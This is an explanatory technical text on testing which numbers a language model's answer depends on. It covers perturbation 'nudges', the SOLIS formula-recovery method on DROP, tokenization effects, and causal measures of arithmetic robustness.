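The year is a look-up number. Its nudged values run from 2005 to 2015, skipping 2010, while the question still asks about 2010. After every nudge, then, the passage no longer gives visitor figures for the year in the question, and there are several things a model might do:

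- It might overlook the mismatch and answer 499287 all ten times. Neither count marks the year.
- It might notice the mismatch and give the same new answer every time, such as 0. That makes ten flips but only one distinct answer, so only the flip count marks the year.
- It might fall back on whatever else the passage offers. Bangkok's hotels had 15,031,244 guests in 2010, for instance, and a model short of a visitor count might use a figure like that in some runs and not in others. With three or more different answers among the ten, the distinct-answer count marks the year, and the flip count nearly always will too.

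A year is correctly marked, because the answer does depend on it, but the mark causes a problem at the next stage. SOLIS treats every marked number as an operand, and Zhou and colleagues use "number" and "operand" interchangeably. SOLIS would therefore replace the 2010 too, and the model would have to answer a question about 2010 from a passage about, say, the year 4.

### From small numbers to a formula

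SOLIS replaces each marked number with a random whole number from 1 to 20, which Zhou and colleagues call an anchor number. It keeps the anchors in the same order as the original numbers where possible, so the anchor for Thai visitors is larger than the one for foreign visitors. They do this to disturb the passage as little as possible.

Keeping the order also stops a positive difference from turning negative, which later work showed can cause errors. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, tested open models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Several got nearly every subtraction right when the result was positive but fewer than 5 per cent right when it was negative, often because they left out the minus sign. Given 7 Thai and 10 foreign visitors, such a model might well answer 3 where the formula needs −3. After training to follow instructions,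 nearly all the models scored above 90 per cent on the negative cases.

Suppose the nudges have marked the two visitor figures and nothing else. Call the Thai figure x₁, the foreign figure x₂ and the answer y. The model answers the question for three pairs of anchor numbers:

| Thai visitors, x₁ | Foreign visitors, x₂ | Model's answer, y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 | 4 | 11 |
| 18 | 16 | 2 |

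If the formula has the form y = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c, the answers give three equations:

10a + 7b + c = 3
15a + 4b + c = 11
18a + 16b + c = 2

Subtracting the top equation from each of the others removes c and leaves 5a − 3b = 8 and 8a + 9b = −1. Multiplying 5a − 3b = 8 by three and adding 8a + 9b = −1 gives 23a = 23, so a = 1. It follows that b = −1 and c = 0, and the formula is

y = x₁ − x₂.

A program then computes 26,861,095 − 11,361,808 and returns 15,499,287. The model has supplied the reading of the question and three very easy subtractions.

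SOLIS uses a longer equation than this so that it can also cover multiplication and division. For two operands, the equation is

a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃y + a₄x₁x₂ + a₅x₁y + a₆x₂y + a₇x₁x₂y = 0.

The formula y = x₁ − x₂ becomes x₁ − x₂ − y = 0, and y = x₁ / x₂ becomes x₁ − x₂y = 0. The general equation has eight unknown coefficients. Multiplying them all by the same nonzero factor gives an equivalent equation, so seven groups of anchor numbers are enough once the scale is fixed. Zhou and colleagues fix it by requiring the coefficients to add up to 1.

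As stated, that condition excludes plain multiplication and division. For example, the formula y = x₁x₂ becomes y − x₁x₂ = 0, and its coefficients add up to zero whatever factor multiplies them. This matters very little on DROP. Of the formulas that SOLIS recovered with one of the team's models, 54.25 per cent were subtractions, 36.49 per cent subtracted a number from a constant (usually to find the rest of 100 per cent), 8.92 per cent were additions, and the remaining 0.34 per cent combined addition and subtraction.

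A bigger practical problem is that models sometimes get even the small sums wrong. Suppose the model answers 3 instead of 2 for the pair 18 and 16. Solving the three equations exactly then gives a ≈ 1.043, b ≈ −0.928 and c ≈ −0.942. With these values, the formula gives a Bangkok difference of about 17.49 million, which is nearly two million too high.

The team therefore added a search-based solver. It allows only −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients, and only −100, −1, 0, 1 and 100 as the constant. For two operands, that leaves at most 5 × 3⁷ = 10,935 candidates. The solver tries each candidate on all the anchor groups and counts how many of the model's answers it reproduces exactly. If the highest count reaches a set threshold, the solver picks that formula. Otherwise it picks the formula with the smallest total error. If the model gets one of six anchor groups wrong, x₁ − x₂ still matches the other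 five.

Another solver, simulated annealing, starts from random coefficients and changes them one at a time. It usually keeps changes that reduce the error and occasionally keeps one that doesn't. It works better when there are many operands, but it can return a formula that isn't the best.

Some mistakes in the nudging stage do less harm than others. If nudging picks out a number that the formula doesn't need, the solver can give it a coefficient of zero, provided that the model still answers sensibly when the number changes. The extra number does require a few more runs, since on DROP the team used six anchor groups for two operands, eight for three and ten for four.

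Missing an operand usually makes the method fail. If the nudges find the Thai figure but not the foreign one, the model is given a passage in which Bangkok had 10 Thai visitors and 11,361,808 foreign ones. The model still has to subtract an eight-digit number, and the search solver has no constant large enough to describe the result. For this purpose, a rule that marks too many numbers is better than one that marks too few.

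### What the method achieved on DROP

Zhou and colleagues tested the solvers on the DROP questions whose answers are numbers. They also reported separate scores for answers above 1,000, which they counted as hard. The models included BART, a language model with about 350 million parameters (the values adjusted during training), and PoET-SQL, which is the same size but was further trained to imitate programs.

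| Solver | BART, all numeric | BART, above 1,000 | PoET-SQL, all numeric | PoET-SQL, above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.4 | 30.4 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| exact equations | 69.3 | 46.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| simulated annealing | 71.7 | 52.8 | 80.5 | 73.0 |
| search | 75.2 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 76.9 |

The scores are F1, which on DROP measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one. Since a wrong number scores zero, F1 on these questions is close to the percentage that the model got right. The search solver raised BART's score from 66.4 to 75.2 on all numeric questions, and from 30.4 to 64.8 on those with answers above 1,000. (The paper prints the second gain as 30.4 points, but the two scores differ by 34.4, so one of the figures must be wrong.) The biggest gains are on large answers from a model with little arithmetic training, as one would expect.

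Over all DROP questions, including those that ask for names or dates, SOLIS raised BART's score from 70.6 to 76.1. PoET-SQL had the highest score with SOLIS, 82.0, but QDGAT, a system built specially for this dataset, scored 87.1. On questions that ask for dates, SOLIS lowered the scores of three of the four models by about a point. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that SOLIS looks for sums and may sometimes find a spurious one in a passage with many years.

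GPT-3 also improved on numeric questions, from 64.7 to 68.7, although the team made only one substitution to save on calls to OpenAI's service.

None of these figures measures how accurate the nudging step is. Zhou and colleagues report that models are sensitive to slight changes in the numbers they use, but they don't say how often the ten-nudge rule picked the right operands, marked a year or an unused number, or missed an operand. They could have checked this directly by comparing the marked numbers with operands that human readers identified. They could also have given the solvers the correct operands and measured how much the final score rose.

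When SOLIS corrects a wrong answer, the nudges must nearly always have marked every operand, because the solver could hardly have found the formula otherwise. The net gain on BART's hard questions was thirty points or more, so this must have happened for at least about three in ten of them.

The failures are harder to interpret. With the search solver, SOLIS still got about 35 per cent of the hard questions wrong. Some of these failures may come from missed operands, and others from wrong answers to the small sums. SOLIS also cannot express the formulas for some questions, such as those asking for the longest of several plays.

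Other results in the paper suggest that much of the improvement comes from the later stages. On AddSub, a set of short word problems containing few numbers, GPT-3's score rose from 66.6 to 89.4 when the team prompted it to reason step by step without examples, and finding the operands was probably not the main difficulty. In tests on bare sums, adding more anchor groups helped a great deal, especially with four operands.

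### How much of the arithmetic problem remains

The strongest models no longer need this kind of help with numbers of the size found in passages. In October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 additions and multiplications. With reasoning switched on, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered every sum of up to 100 digits and every product of numbers with up to 20 digits. Their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The comparison didn't include subtraction, but the Bangkok figures have only eight digits.

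Models from a year earlier did worse when they had to answer immediately. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others to add two numbers and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and most of the models got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. The two experiments used different models and different instructions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from newer models and how much from letting a model reason first.

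Bie and colleagues traced most of the errors to digits the model had misaligned or to mistakes in carrying. The 2022 list includes a model that subtracted 9.94 from 16.33 and got 6.49 instead of 6.39, the answer you get if you forget to borrow. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, nearly all its errors disappeared, and the rest came from not using the code or from miscopying its result.

Small models still struggle with ten-digit sums. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has more than twice as many parameters as BART, got none of Mohsenvand's twenty right, with or without reasoning. The larger Qwen3.5-27B got 18 right with reasoning.

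A strong model, then, makes few arithmetic errors for the anchor numbers to correct. Accurate arithmetic also makes it easier to find which numbers an answer depends on. If a model adds and subtracts correctly, every nudge to a number in a sum produces a different answer, so three nudges are enough to reach the threshold of three. A passage with 20 numbers would then take 60 nudged runs instead of 200.

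## Which kinds of question the test can and cannot handle

When the test gives a wrong result on a real model, either the test or the model may be at fault. If we assume that the model answers every question perfectly, any wrong result must come from the test.

The list of errors that Zhou and colleagues compiled includes a football passage that is useful here. A kicker, Dave Rayner, makes field goals of 23, 54 and 46 yards. The ten nudges replace the 23 with values from 18 to 28, the 54 with values from 49 to 59, and the 46 with values from 41 to 51. This is how a perfect model would answer four questions about the kicks:

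| Question | Original answer | Nudging the 23 | Nudging the 54 | Nudging the 46 | Numbers marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many yards in total? | 123 | ten totals from 118 to 128 | ten totals from 118 to 128 | ten totals from 118 to 128 | 23, 54, 46 |
| How long was the longest kick? | 54 | 54 every time | ten lengths from 49 to 59 | 54 every time | 54 |
| How many field goals were there? | 3 | 3 every time | 3 every time | 3 every time | none |
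| Was the longest kick over 50 yards? | yes | yes every time | no twice, yes eight times | yes every time | none |

The total is the easy case, since every nudge changes the sum and the test marks all three numbers.

For the question about the longest kick, the test marks only the 54. The largest nudge raises the 46 to 51, which is still less than 54. The test correctly identifies where the number in the answer came from, but it misses two other numbers the answer depends on, because the answer would be 60 if either of the other kicks were 60 yards.

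Whether the test marks the second-longest kick depends on how close it is to the longest. If it were 52 yards instead of 46, three of the nudges would take it past 54, and the test would mark it. At 51 yards, two of the nudges would take it past 54, giving the answers 54, 55 and 56. The test would then mark it if the tester counts distinct answers, but not if the tester counts flips. At 50 yards, the test would not mark it by either count.

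The missing numbers could cause SOLIS, the longer method that the nudges were designed for, to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When only the 54 is marked, SOLIS replaces it with a number from 1 to 20, which makes the 46 the longest kick. The model then correctly answers 46 every time, but none of the formulas that the search solver tries can produce a constant 46.

Marking nothing is correct for the number of field goals, as it was for the count of Kasay's kicks, but this doesn't mean the model ignored those parts of the passage. Erasure is the better test of which sentences the model used.

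In the last question, the test clearly misses the 54, which determines the answer. Only the nudges to 49 and 50 change the answer, and the rule requires at least three distinct answers in one version and at least three flips in the other. Counting distinct answers can never mark a number in a yes-or-no question, because only two answers are possible. Counting flips would mark the longest kick only if it were between 48 and 53 yards long.

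These difficult types are common. Dua and colleagues sorted 350 DROP questions by the reasoning they require, placing some in more than one group. Comparison came up in 18.2 per cent of the questions, counting in 16.5 per cent and sorting in 11.7 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for subtraction and 11.7 per cent for addition.

One of the comparison questions asks whether a king named Charles travelled first to Castile or to Barcelona. He sailed to Castile in 1517 and went to Barcelona in May 1518. Changing 1517 to any year from 1519 to 1522 reverses the order, so four of the ten nudges change the answer. Counting flips marks 1517 as a number the answer depends on, but counting distinct answers misses it. If he had gone to Barcelona in 1530, both methods would miss it, because none of the nudges would reverse the order.

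### Repeated numbers, rounded answers and zeros

Suppose the report of Rayner's game ends with a sentence about the 54-yard kick being his longest of the season, so the 54 appears twice. If a tester changes only the first mention to 55, the passage gives two lengths for the same kick, and even a perfect model can't determine which is right. If the model uses the second mention, its total is still 123.

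If a passage states the same number twice, the test may still mark one of the mentions. For example, a model that always uses the later mention will change its answer when the tester nudges that one. But if the passage states the number three times and the model uses the majority value, nudging one mention at a time will never change the answer, and the test will mark none of them.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much repetition affects erasure. They studied questions about long documents with charts and tables. One survey figure, 92 per cent, for example, appears in four places on two pages. In a sample from one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions relied on a fact that the document repeats outside the marked evidence. After human reviewers made corrections, the share was nearer a third. In financial reports it was more than half.

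They then gave four models a few pages that contained a fact at its marked location and a copy of it elsewhere, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. When they covered only the marked location, the models still answered between 76 and 94 per cent of these questions correctly. When they covered every copy they knew of, that fell to between 20 and 53 per cent. So for roughly half of the questions, erasing a single location would make it look unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact. The experiment used only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect was large in all four.

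The percentages may not apply to nudges. Nudging one copy of a number creates a contradiction with the other copy that the model may detect, unlike covering one copy.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which estimates each part's contribution by deleting many random combinations of parts. When a fact had copies, ContextCite split the credit among them, so the marked location received about a third of the usual score, while all the copies together received about as much as a single location normally would.

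When a passage repeats a number, the remedy is to give every copy the same new value at once. The copies can be hard to find because a figure such as 41 per cent can occur several times with unrelated meanings. When Yuan and colleagues covered every block of text that contained a matching string, only about 27 per cent of the extra blocks were real copies. Having a model check each candidate raised this to about 61 per cent. A search for matching digits can also miss a copy written differently, such as "a dozen" for 12.

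Even changing all the copies together shows only that the answer depends on the fact. It doesn't show which copy the model read.

The test can also miss a number that the answer depends on when the answer is rounded. The Bangkok passage gives 26,861,095 Thai visitors. If the question asks for this figure to the nearest tenth of a million, the answer is 26.9 million, and it stays the same after all ten nudges. The figure would have to fall by more than 11,095, or rise by at least 88,905, to change the answer. Similarly, Thai visitors were about 70 per cent of the total, and adding or removing five of them doesn't visibly change that percentage.

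The test misses a factor in a product when the other factor is zero. Suppose a team scores 0 touchdowns worth 6 points each, for 0 × 6 = 0 points. Changing one factor by k changes the product by k times the other factor, so nudging the 6 leaves the product at zero every time and the test misses it. Nudging the 0 gives ten different products, so the test marks it.

### How large should a nudge be?

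The 2022 rule bases the size of a nudge on the number's last digit, so its largest nudge is 22 per cent of a 23-yard kick but only about 0.00002 per cent of 26,861,095.

The size of the step also depends on how the writer wrote the number. The last digit of the painting's price, "$16.3 million", is in the tenths of a million, so the nudges move the price by up to $500,000. If the passage gave the price as $16,300,000, the same nudges would move it by at most $5.

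Small counts have the opposite problem, since three of the ten nudges to a quarterback's 2 interceptions go below zero. A model should ignore the negative count if the question is about something else, but it might point it out or decline to answer, and a tester comparing replies could record that as a flip. Three such replies are enough for the test to wrongly flag the number of interceptions.

A language model receives numbers as text, and nudges of the same size can change that text by very different amounts. Lowering 1,999 by one changes a single digit, while raising it by one changes all four.

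### How models split and represent numbers

A model's tokenizer splits each number into tokens before the model processes it, and the split differs between models. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, list Mistral, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 among the models that give each digit its own token. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 are among those that have tokens for several digits. In OpenAI's recent open models and newer versions of Llama, every number of up to three digits has its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). GPT-style tokenizers divide longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

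The two nudges to 1999, written without a comma, therefore look like this:

| Nudge | One token per digit | Groups of three from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 1998 | 1·9·9·9 becomes 1·9·9·8 (one token of four changes) | 199·9 becomes 199·8 (one token of two changes) |
| 1999 to 2000 | 1·9·9·9 becomes 2·0·0·0 (all four change) | 199·9 becomes 200·0 (both change) |

A comma moves the token boundary, so that 1,999 splits into 1 and 999, and this can affect the answer. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that some models do arithmetic as well or better when numbers have commas in the usual places. A tester should therefore keep the original punctuation, or the nudge will change the number's format as well as its value.

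How the model splits the answer into tokens also matters. Baeumel and colleagues use the sum 347 + 231 = 578. Changing 231 to 232 changes the answer to 579. A model with three-digit tokens then has to produce a different first token, but a model with one token per digit still starts with 5 and 7, and only its third token changes. For the second model, a tester who calculates the graded score from the probability of the first token alone would see no effect, so the score has to use the probability of the whole answer.

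Baeumel and colleagues trained small models only to add three-digit numbers, and independently varied how the input and output were split into tokens. Models that split the answer the same way performed similarly, regardless of how they split the input. This is some reason to worry less about how a nudge changes the input tokens, although these models were never trained on passages of text.

Research suggests that digits still matter inside larger models after tokenization. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained probes, simple programs designed to read information from a model's internal state. In both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the probes recovered all the digits of a number about nine times in ten. Probes for the whole value succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also describes separate circuits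 for separate digit positions.

Llama 3 8B's mistakes are consistent with this. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong. Levy and Geva also asked it which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6 per cent of the time when the units differed and 8 per cent of the time when the hundreds differed. Small differences were therefore no harder for it to detect than large ones, which helps a test that relies on small changes.

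Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found that many kinds of model represent numbers internally with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A step of 1 changes a number's place in all three patterns, but a step of 10 changes its place in none. If a tester wants a larger nudge, raising 54 to 64 leaves these features unchanged, while raising it to 67 changes them along with the number's size.

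*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between representations of numbers in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The distances followed ratios more closely than differences, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. Adding five to 23 therefore changes the representation much more than adding five to 1,000.

One of the models needed a difference of roughly 20 per cent (the estimate ranges from 4 to 36 per cent) to reliably compare quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". When both numbers were in digits, the same model was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Small nudges are therefore most likely to go undetected where the model has to estimate.

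Two numbers can also be close in size but differ in most of their digits, or differ in only one digit but be far apart in size. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how similar pairs of numbers were. The ratings depended on both the ratio of the two numbers and how many digits would have to change to turn one into the other.

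They then described someone who needs a chemical at 785 parts per million and has to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. The second is much closer in value, but the first shares more digits with 785. On three-digit problems like this, Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube 37 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 0.02 per cent. For a weaker model, a nudge of 100 could therefore be a smaller change than a nudge of 6.

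These results support using several different kinds of step. The 2022 rule already varies the last digit, but it has no steps that make a large number noticeably larger or smaller.

### Larger steps, thresholds and pairs

One remedy is to change each number by a percentage of its value. Raising the Thai visitor figure by 10 per cent changes the rounded answer from 26.9 million to 29.5 million, so a relative step detects the number that the small nudges missed. This needs no extra runs if relative steps replace some of the existing nudges, but it makes the passage less natural. A step of 10 per cent turns the year 2010 into 1809, so years need fixed steps, and counts need whole-number steps that don't take them below zero.

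When the tester suspects a threshold, it makes more sense to change the number enough to cross it. For the question about 50 yards, changing the 54 to 47 flips the answer. For the question about the longest kick, the thresholds are the lengths of the other kicks, so the tester can move each number above the longest and then below the shortest. Changing the 46 or the 23 to 60 makes it the longest kick, so the test now marks all three numbers.

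This takes two extra runs per number, or 40 for a passage with 20 numbers, on top of the usual 200. The tester also has to know which numbers are comparable, because raising the length of a field goal above the year would test nothing useful. A single flip has to count as evidence, without the threshold of three to guard against stray answers, so with a real model the tester would have to repeat the runs that flip. Marking more numbers also adds computation to the rest of SOLIS, which Zhou and colleagues say must substitute numbers at least 50 times when there are five operands.

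Changing one number at a time misses any number that affects the answer only when another number changes too. In the question about 50 yards, changing the 46 alone cannot alter the answer, because the 54 already makes it "yes". But if the tester first changes the 54 to 49, the answer becomes "no", and changing the 46 to 51 then turns it back to "yes".

Changing numbers in pairs can reveal this. It also works for a number that appears twice, if both copies get the same new value, and for the product with zero. If the 0 touchdowns become 2, the total is 12 points, and changing the 6 to 7 then makes it 14. In the touchdown and field-goal examples, the tester has to compare the result of changing both numbers with the result of changing only one of them. Otherwise any pair containing an operand of a sum would appear to matter, even when the other number is irrelevant.

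A passage with n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 numbers. Applying the same ten nudges to both members of each pair takes 1,900 runs, and trying every combination of ten nudges to one and ten to the other takes 19,000. Passages with this many numbers are common in DROP. According to *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks* (2021), a quarter of the numerical questions in DROP's development set have passages with more than 23 numbers, and therefore at least 276 pairs.

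A tester who is only looking for repeated numbers can save most of this effort by grouping numbers that have the same value. This also helps with facts that appear more than twice, such as the survey figure that appeared in four places. Changing only two of the four copies could leave the answer intact, and 20 numbers form 4,845 possible groups of four. When the tester can't guess the combinations in advance, they can keep the number of runs manageable by estimating Shapley values from a random sample of sets of changes.

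## Separating correct responses to a number from incorrect ones

The ten nudges in the 2022 rule show only whether the answer changes, so they mark the same operands whether a model adds two field goals or subtracts them. To tell these models apart, the tester has to know how each change should affect the answer. Changes that should have no effect are especially useful.

Stolfo and colleagues built the framework that they published in 2022 and revised in 2023 around this idea. In their tree problem, where Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, a model that calculates correctly should give a new answer for 13 and 13 and the old answer for 10 and 15, which is a result-preserving change. Here it is beside four imaginary models that go wrong in different ways:

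| What the model does | 12 and 13 | 13 and 13 | 10 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds the numbers | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| multiplies them | 156 | 169 | 150 |
| doubles the first number | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| always answers 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| adds the numbers, then adds 2 | 27 | 28 | 27 |

The model that multiplies and the one that doubles the first number both fail on 10 and 15, because their answers change when they should stay the same. The model that always answers 25 fails on 13 and 13, where its answer should change. But passing both checks doesn't prove that a model calculates correctly, because the model that adds 2 too many changes its answer exactly when it should and still gets every answer wrong.

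### Total and direct effects

Stolfo and colleagues turn the two kinds of change into two averages. Write n′ for the new numbers, P for the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers before the change, and P′ for the probabilities afterwards. If δ(P, P′) measures how much the model's output has changed, then

total effect = E[ δ(P, P′) ], with n′ drawn from P(N)

direct effect = E[ δ(P, P′) ], with n′ drawn from P(N | G)

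where E stands for the average, N for the numbers in the problem and G for the correct answer. The formulas differ only in which new numbers they allow. Mark's problem, with whole numbers and a total of at most 300, has 44,850 possible pairs. The total effect draws on all of them, and the direct effect only on the 24 pairs that add up to 25.

The word "direct" comes from a causal diagram. When someone adds correctly, the numbers affect the answer only through their sum. If the answer changes while the sum stays fixed, the numbers must be affecting it by another route. Stolfo and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 100 + 100 correctly. It may be adding, or its answer may come from familiarity with the number 100. Holding the result fixed is a way to separate these two possibilities.

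They measure the change in output in two ways. The change in prediction is the yes-or-no score for a nudge under another name. By this measure a perfect model has a total effect of 1, provided that every free change alters the correct answer, and a direct effect of 0. The relative change in confidence follows the probability of the correct answer instead. With g for the correct answer before the change and g′ for the correct answer after it,

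δ = ½ · [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ].

The two fractions are the relative fall in probability of the old correct answer and the relative rise in probability of the new one. After a result-preserving change, g and g′ are the same number, and the formula simplifies to ½(ρ + 1/ρ) − 1, where ρ = P(g) / P′(g). This is zero if the probability stays the same and 0.25 if it halves or doubles.

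Measuring either effect involves replacing all the operands at once and averaging over many problems, so the results describe how a model handles numbers in general and can't identify the two numbers that matter in a passage with twenty. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, calls this approach "behavioral interpretability", because it studies a model through its inputs and outputs without examining its internal states.

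### What the GPT models did

Stolfo and colleagues took short word problems from three collections, ASDiv-A, MAWPS and SVAMP, and made 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three. They usually generated 500 pairs of problems from each template, each pair being a problem before and after a change. They rewrote each question as an unfinished statement so that the model would give the answer as its next token, without writing out any working. Numbers went up only to 300, which kept each one to a single token.

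The main experiment covered thirteen models: five sizes of GPT-2, four open models from the research group EleutherAI, and four versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Limited resources restricted the tests of GPT-3 and the largest EleutherAI model, GPT-NeoX, to 20 pairs per template.

The two measures gave very different results for the larger EleutherAI models. The models' most likely answers changed almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. But measured by relative change in confidence, the total effect was about 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and about 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX (20 billion), ratios that seem to show excellent arithmetic.

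An invented example shows how both can be true:

| Numbers | Correct answer | Probability of 25 | Probability of 26 | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 30 |
| 13 and 13 | 26 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 10 and 15 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 35 |

Changing the numbers from 12 and 13 to 13 and 13 lowers the probability of 25 from 0.10 to 0.01 and raises that of 26 from 0.01 to 0.10, so the relative change in confidence is 9. Changing them to 10 and 15 instead, which keeps the total at 25, gives a relative change of only 0.025. The ratio between the two is 360. Probability moves towards the correct total when the total changes, but the model still gets all three problems wrong, with a different most likely answer each time. Dividing by small probabilities also inflates the ratio.

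With GPT-3 Davinci, the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Its direct effect on confidence was the highest of all the models, but its direct effect on predictions was low. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that it kept giving the same answer while the probability it gave that answer varied a lot. The confidence figures for GPT-3 are approximate because OpenAI's service returned probabilities for at most 100 tokens.

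Davinci-003 did best on two-operand problems. Its answer changed after 17 per cent of the changes that kept the correct result the same, and far more often after changes that altered the result. With three operands, its answer changed after 87 per cent of the changes that kept the result the same, so this model had no stable way of adding three numbers in a single step. A model that can write out its steps has an easier task, since it can add two of the numbers and then the third.

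They ran the same comparison on three sizes of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, and on Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA with extra training on everyday instructions such as writing emails. LLaMA splits numbers into digits, so they could use only the change in prediction. The gap between the total and direct effects widened as LLaMA grew. At 7 billion parameters it was 9.0 percentage points, already more than the 5.2 points for GPT-NeoX, which is nearly three times as large. Alpaca's extra training barely widened the gap, to 9.5 points. It made the model's answers change less often, both when the correct answer had stayed the same and when it had changed.

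When Stolfo and colleagues removed the question from the problems and left only the background, the total and direct effects became roughly equal. This supports the method, because without a question there is no correct answer to respond to, and the two effects should not differ. The effects are a poor substitute for accuracy, though. Across templates, the correlation with accuracy was 0.24 for the total effect of the numbers and −0.26 for the direct effect.

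These models are now several generations old, so we shouldn't expect the percentages to hold for current ones. A tester who nudged the numbers and only counted how often the answer changed could have identified the right operands in many of these models without learning whether the models could add.

### Adding a result-preserving change to a nudge test

The same check works on a passage. Suppose nudging has shown that a total of 85 depends on Prater's 43-yard field goal and Kasay's 42-yard one. The tester can then run the model once more with those numbers changed to 44 and 41, which keeps their sum the same. A model that adds them still answers 85, while a changed answer reveals a mistake. A model that subtracts them goes from 1 to 3, and one that mistakenly uses Kasay's 44-yard kick instead of his 42-yard one goes from 87 to 88.

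If the two answers differ, at least one must be wrong, because both versions have the same correct answer. The tester can tell this without knowing that answer. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the tester would first have to run each version several times to rule out chance.

To keep the answer to a subtraction unchanged, both numbers have to move in the same direction by the same amount. Raising each of the Bangkok visitor figures by five gives 26,861,100 and 11,361,813, and the difference is still 15,499,287. But the check fails here, because the model that lost the leading 15 would give the same wrong answer, 499287, both times.

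Multiplication is harder to handle because keeping the product the same may require numbers far from the old ones. In one of Stolfo and colleagues' pairs, a school with 13 buildings of 10 classrooms each becomes a school with 65 buildings of 2 classrooms each. Both have 130 classrooms, but going from 13 to 65 is too large a change to call a nudge. Other products leave almost no choice of new numbers. Apart from swapping the factors, the only way to replace 7 × 11 with two other whole numbers is 1 × 77.

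The check also requires the tester to know the formula, at least roughly. A tester who knows it exactly can calculate the correct answer to each changed problem and compare it with the model's answer, which would also catch the missing 15.

### Is the mistake in the calculation or the reasoning?

Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga did this on a large scale in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They replaced the numbers with letters by hand in 250 questions from GSM8K, a collection of multi-step school maths problems. In one question, Fabian buys x kilograms of apples at z dollars each and y packs of sugar, each p dollars cheaper than a kilogram of apples. The total is xz + (z − p)y. The original numbers give 5 × 2 + (2 − 1) × 3 = 13 dollars.

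Each question had 1,000 variants with numbers from 1 to 99 and another 1,000 with numbers from 1 to 9,999, for a total of 500,000 variants across all questions. Each template had conditions that ruled out results such as a negative price for sugar. The six models tested were open, had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and could reason step by step before answering.

To sort the mistakes, another language model rewrote each wrong solution with letters in place of numbers, and the formula was then checked. Suppose a model works out 5 × 2 + (2 − 1) × 3 and gets 14 instead of 13. The formula is right, so this is a calculation error. If the model leaves out the sugar's lower price and gets 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16, the formula is wrong, so this is a reasoning error. A solution with both kinds of mistake counts as a reasoning error.

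| Per cent of answers | Original numbers | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2 | 88.8 | 52.1 |
| Correct, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.8 | 73.6 | 34.5 |
| Correct, Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 37.3 | 19.4 |
| Calculation errors, average of six models | 3.3 | 17.9 | 44.8 |
| Reasoning errors, average of six models | 9.9 | 14.1 | 19.2 |

Calculation errors made up a quarter of all mistakes on the original numbers, 59 per cent with numbers up to 99, and 72 per cent with numbers up to 9,999. Reasoning errors also nearly doubled, even though only the numbers in the problems had changed, so difficulty with multiplication doesn't explain all the additional mistakes.

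In one question, Samantha washes several loads at a laundromat, pays for each wash, and then pays for the dryers. With numbers up to 99, Llama 3.1 70B got 666 of the 1,000 variants right, and only 48 of its mistakes were reasoning errors. With numbers up to 9,999, it got none right and made 855 reasoning errors. In one of these variants, a washer costs $5,274 and Samantha does 8,762 loads, but the model counted the price of the washer only once instead of once per load.

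Yang and colleagues suspect that longer numbers change the output because they take up more tokens. The output may also change because $5,274 is a more natural price for buying a washing machine than for using one. In either case, the new number changed how the model interpreted the question. Nudges are less likely to do this because they change a number only slightly.

The split between the two kinds of error is approximate. When the researchers checked 50 wrong solutions per model by hand, the rewriting was accurate for 96 per cent of calculation errors but only 79 per cent of reasoning errors. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) criticises the reasoning category for grouping quite different failures together. The original questions came from GSM8K's public training set, so the models may have seen them before, and a model that recalls an answer may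 repeat it after the number changes, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out.

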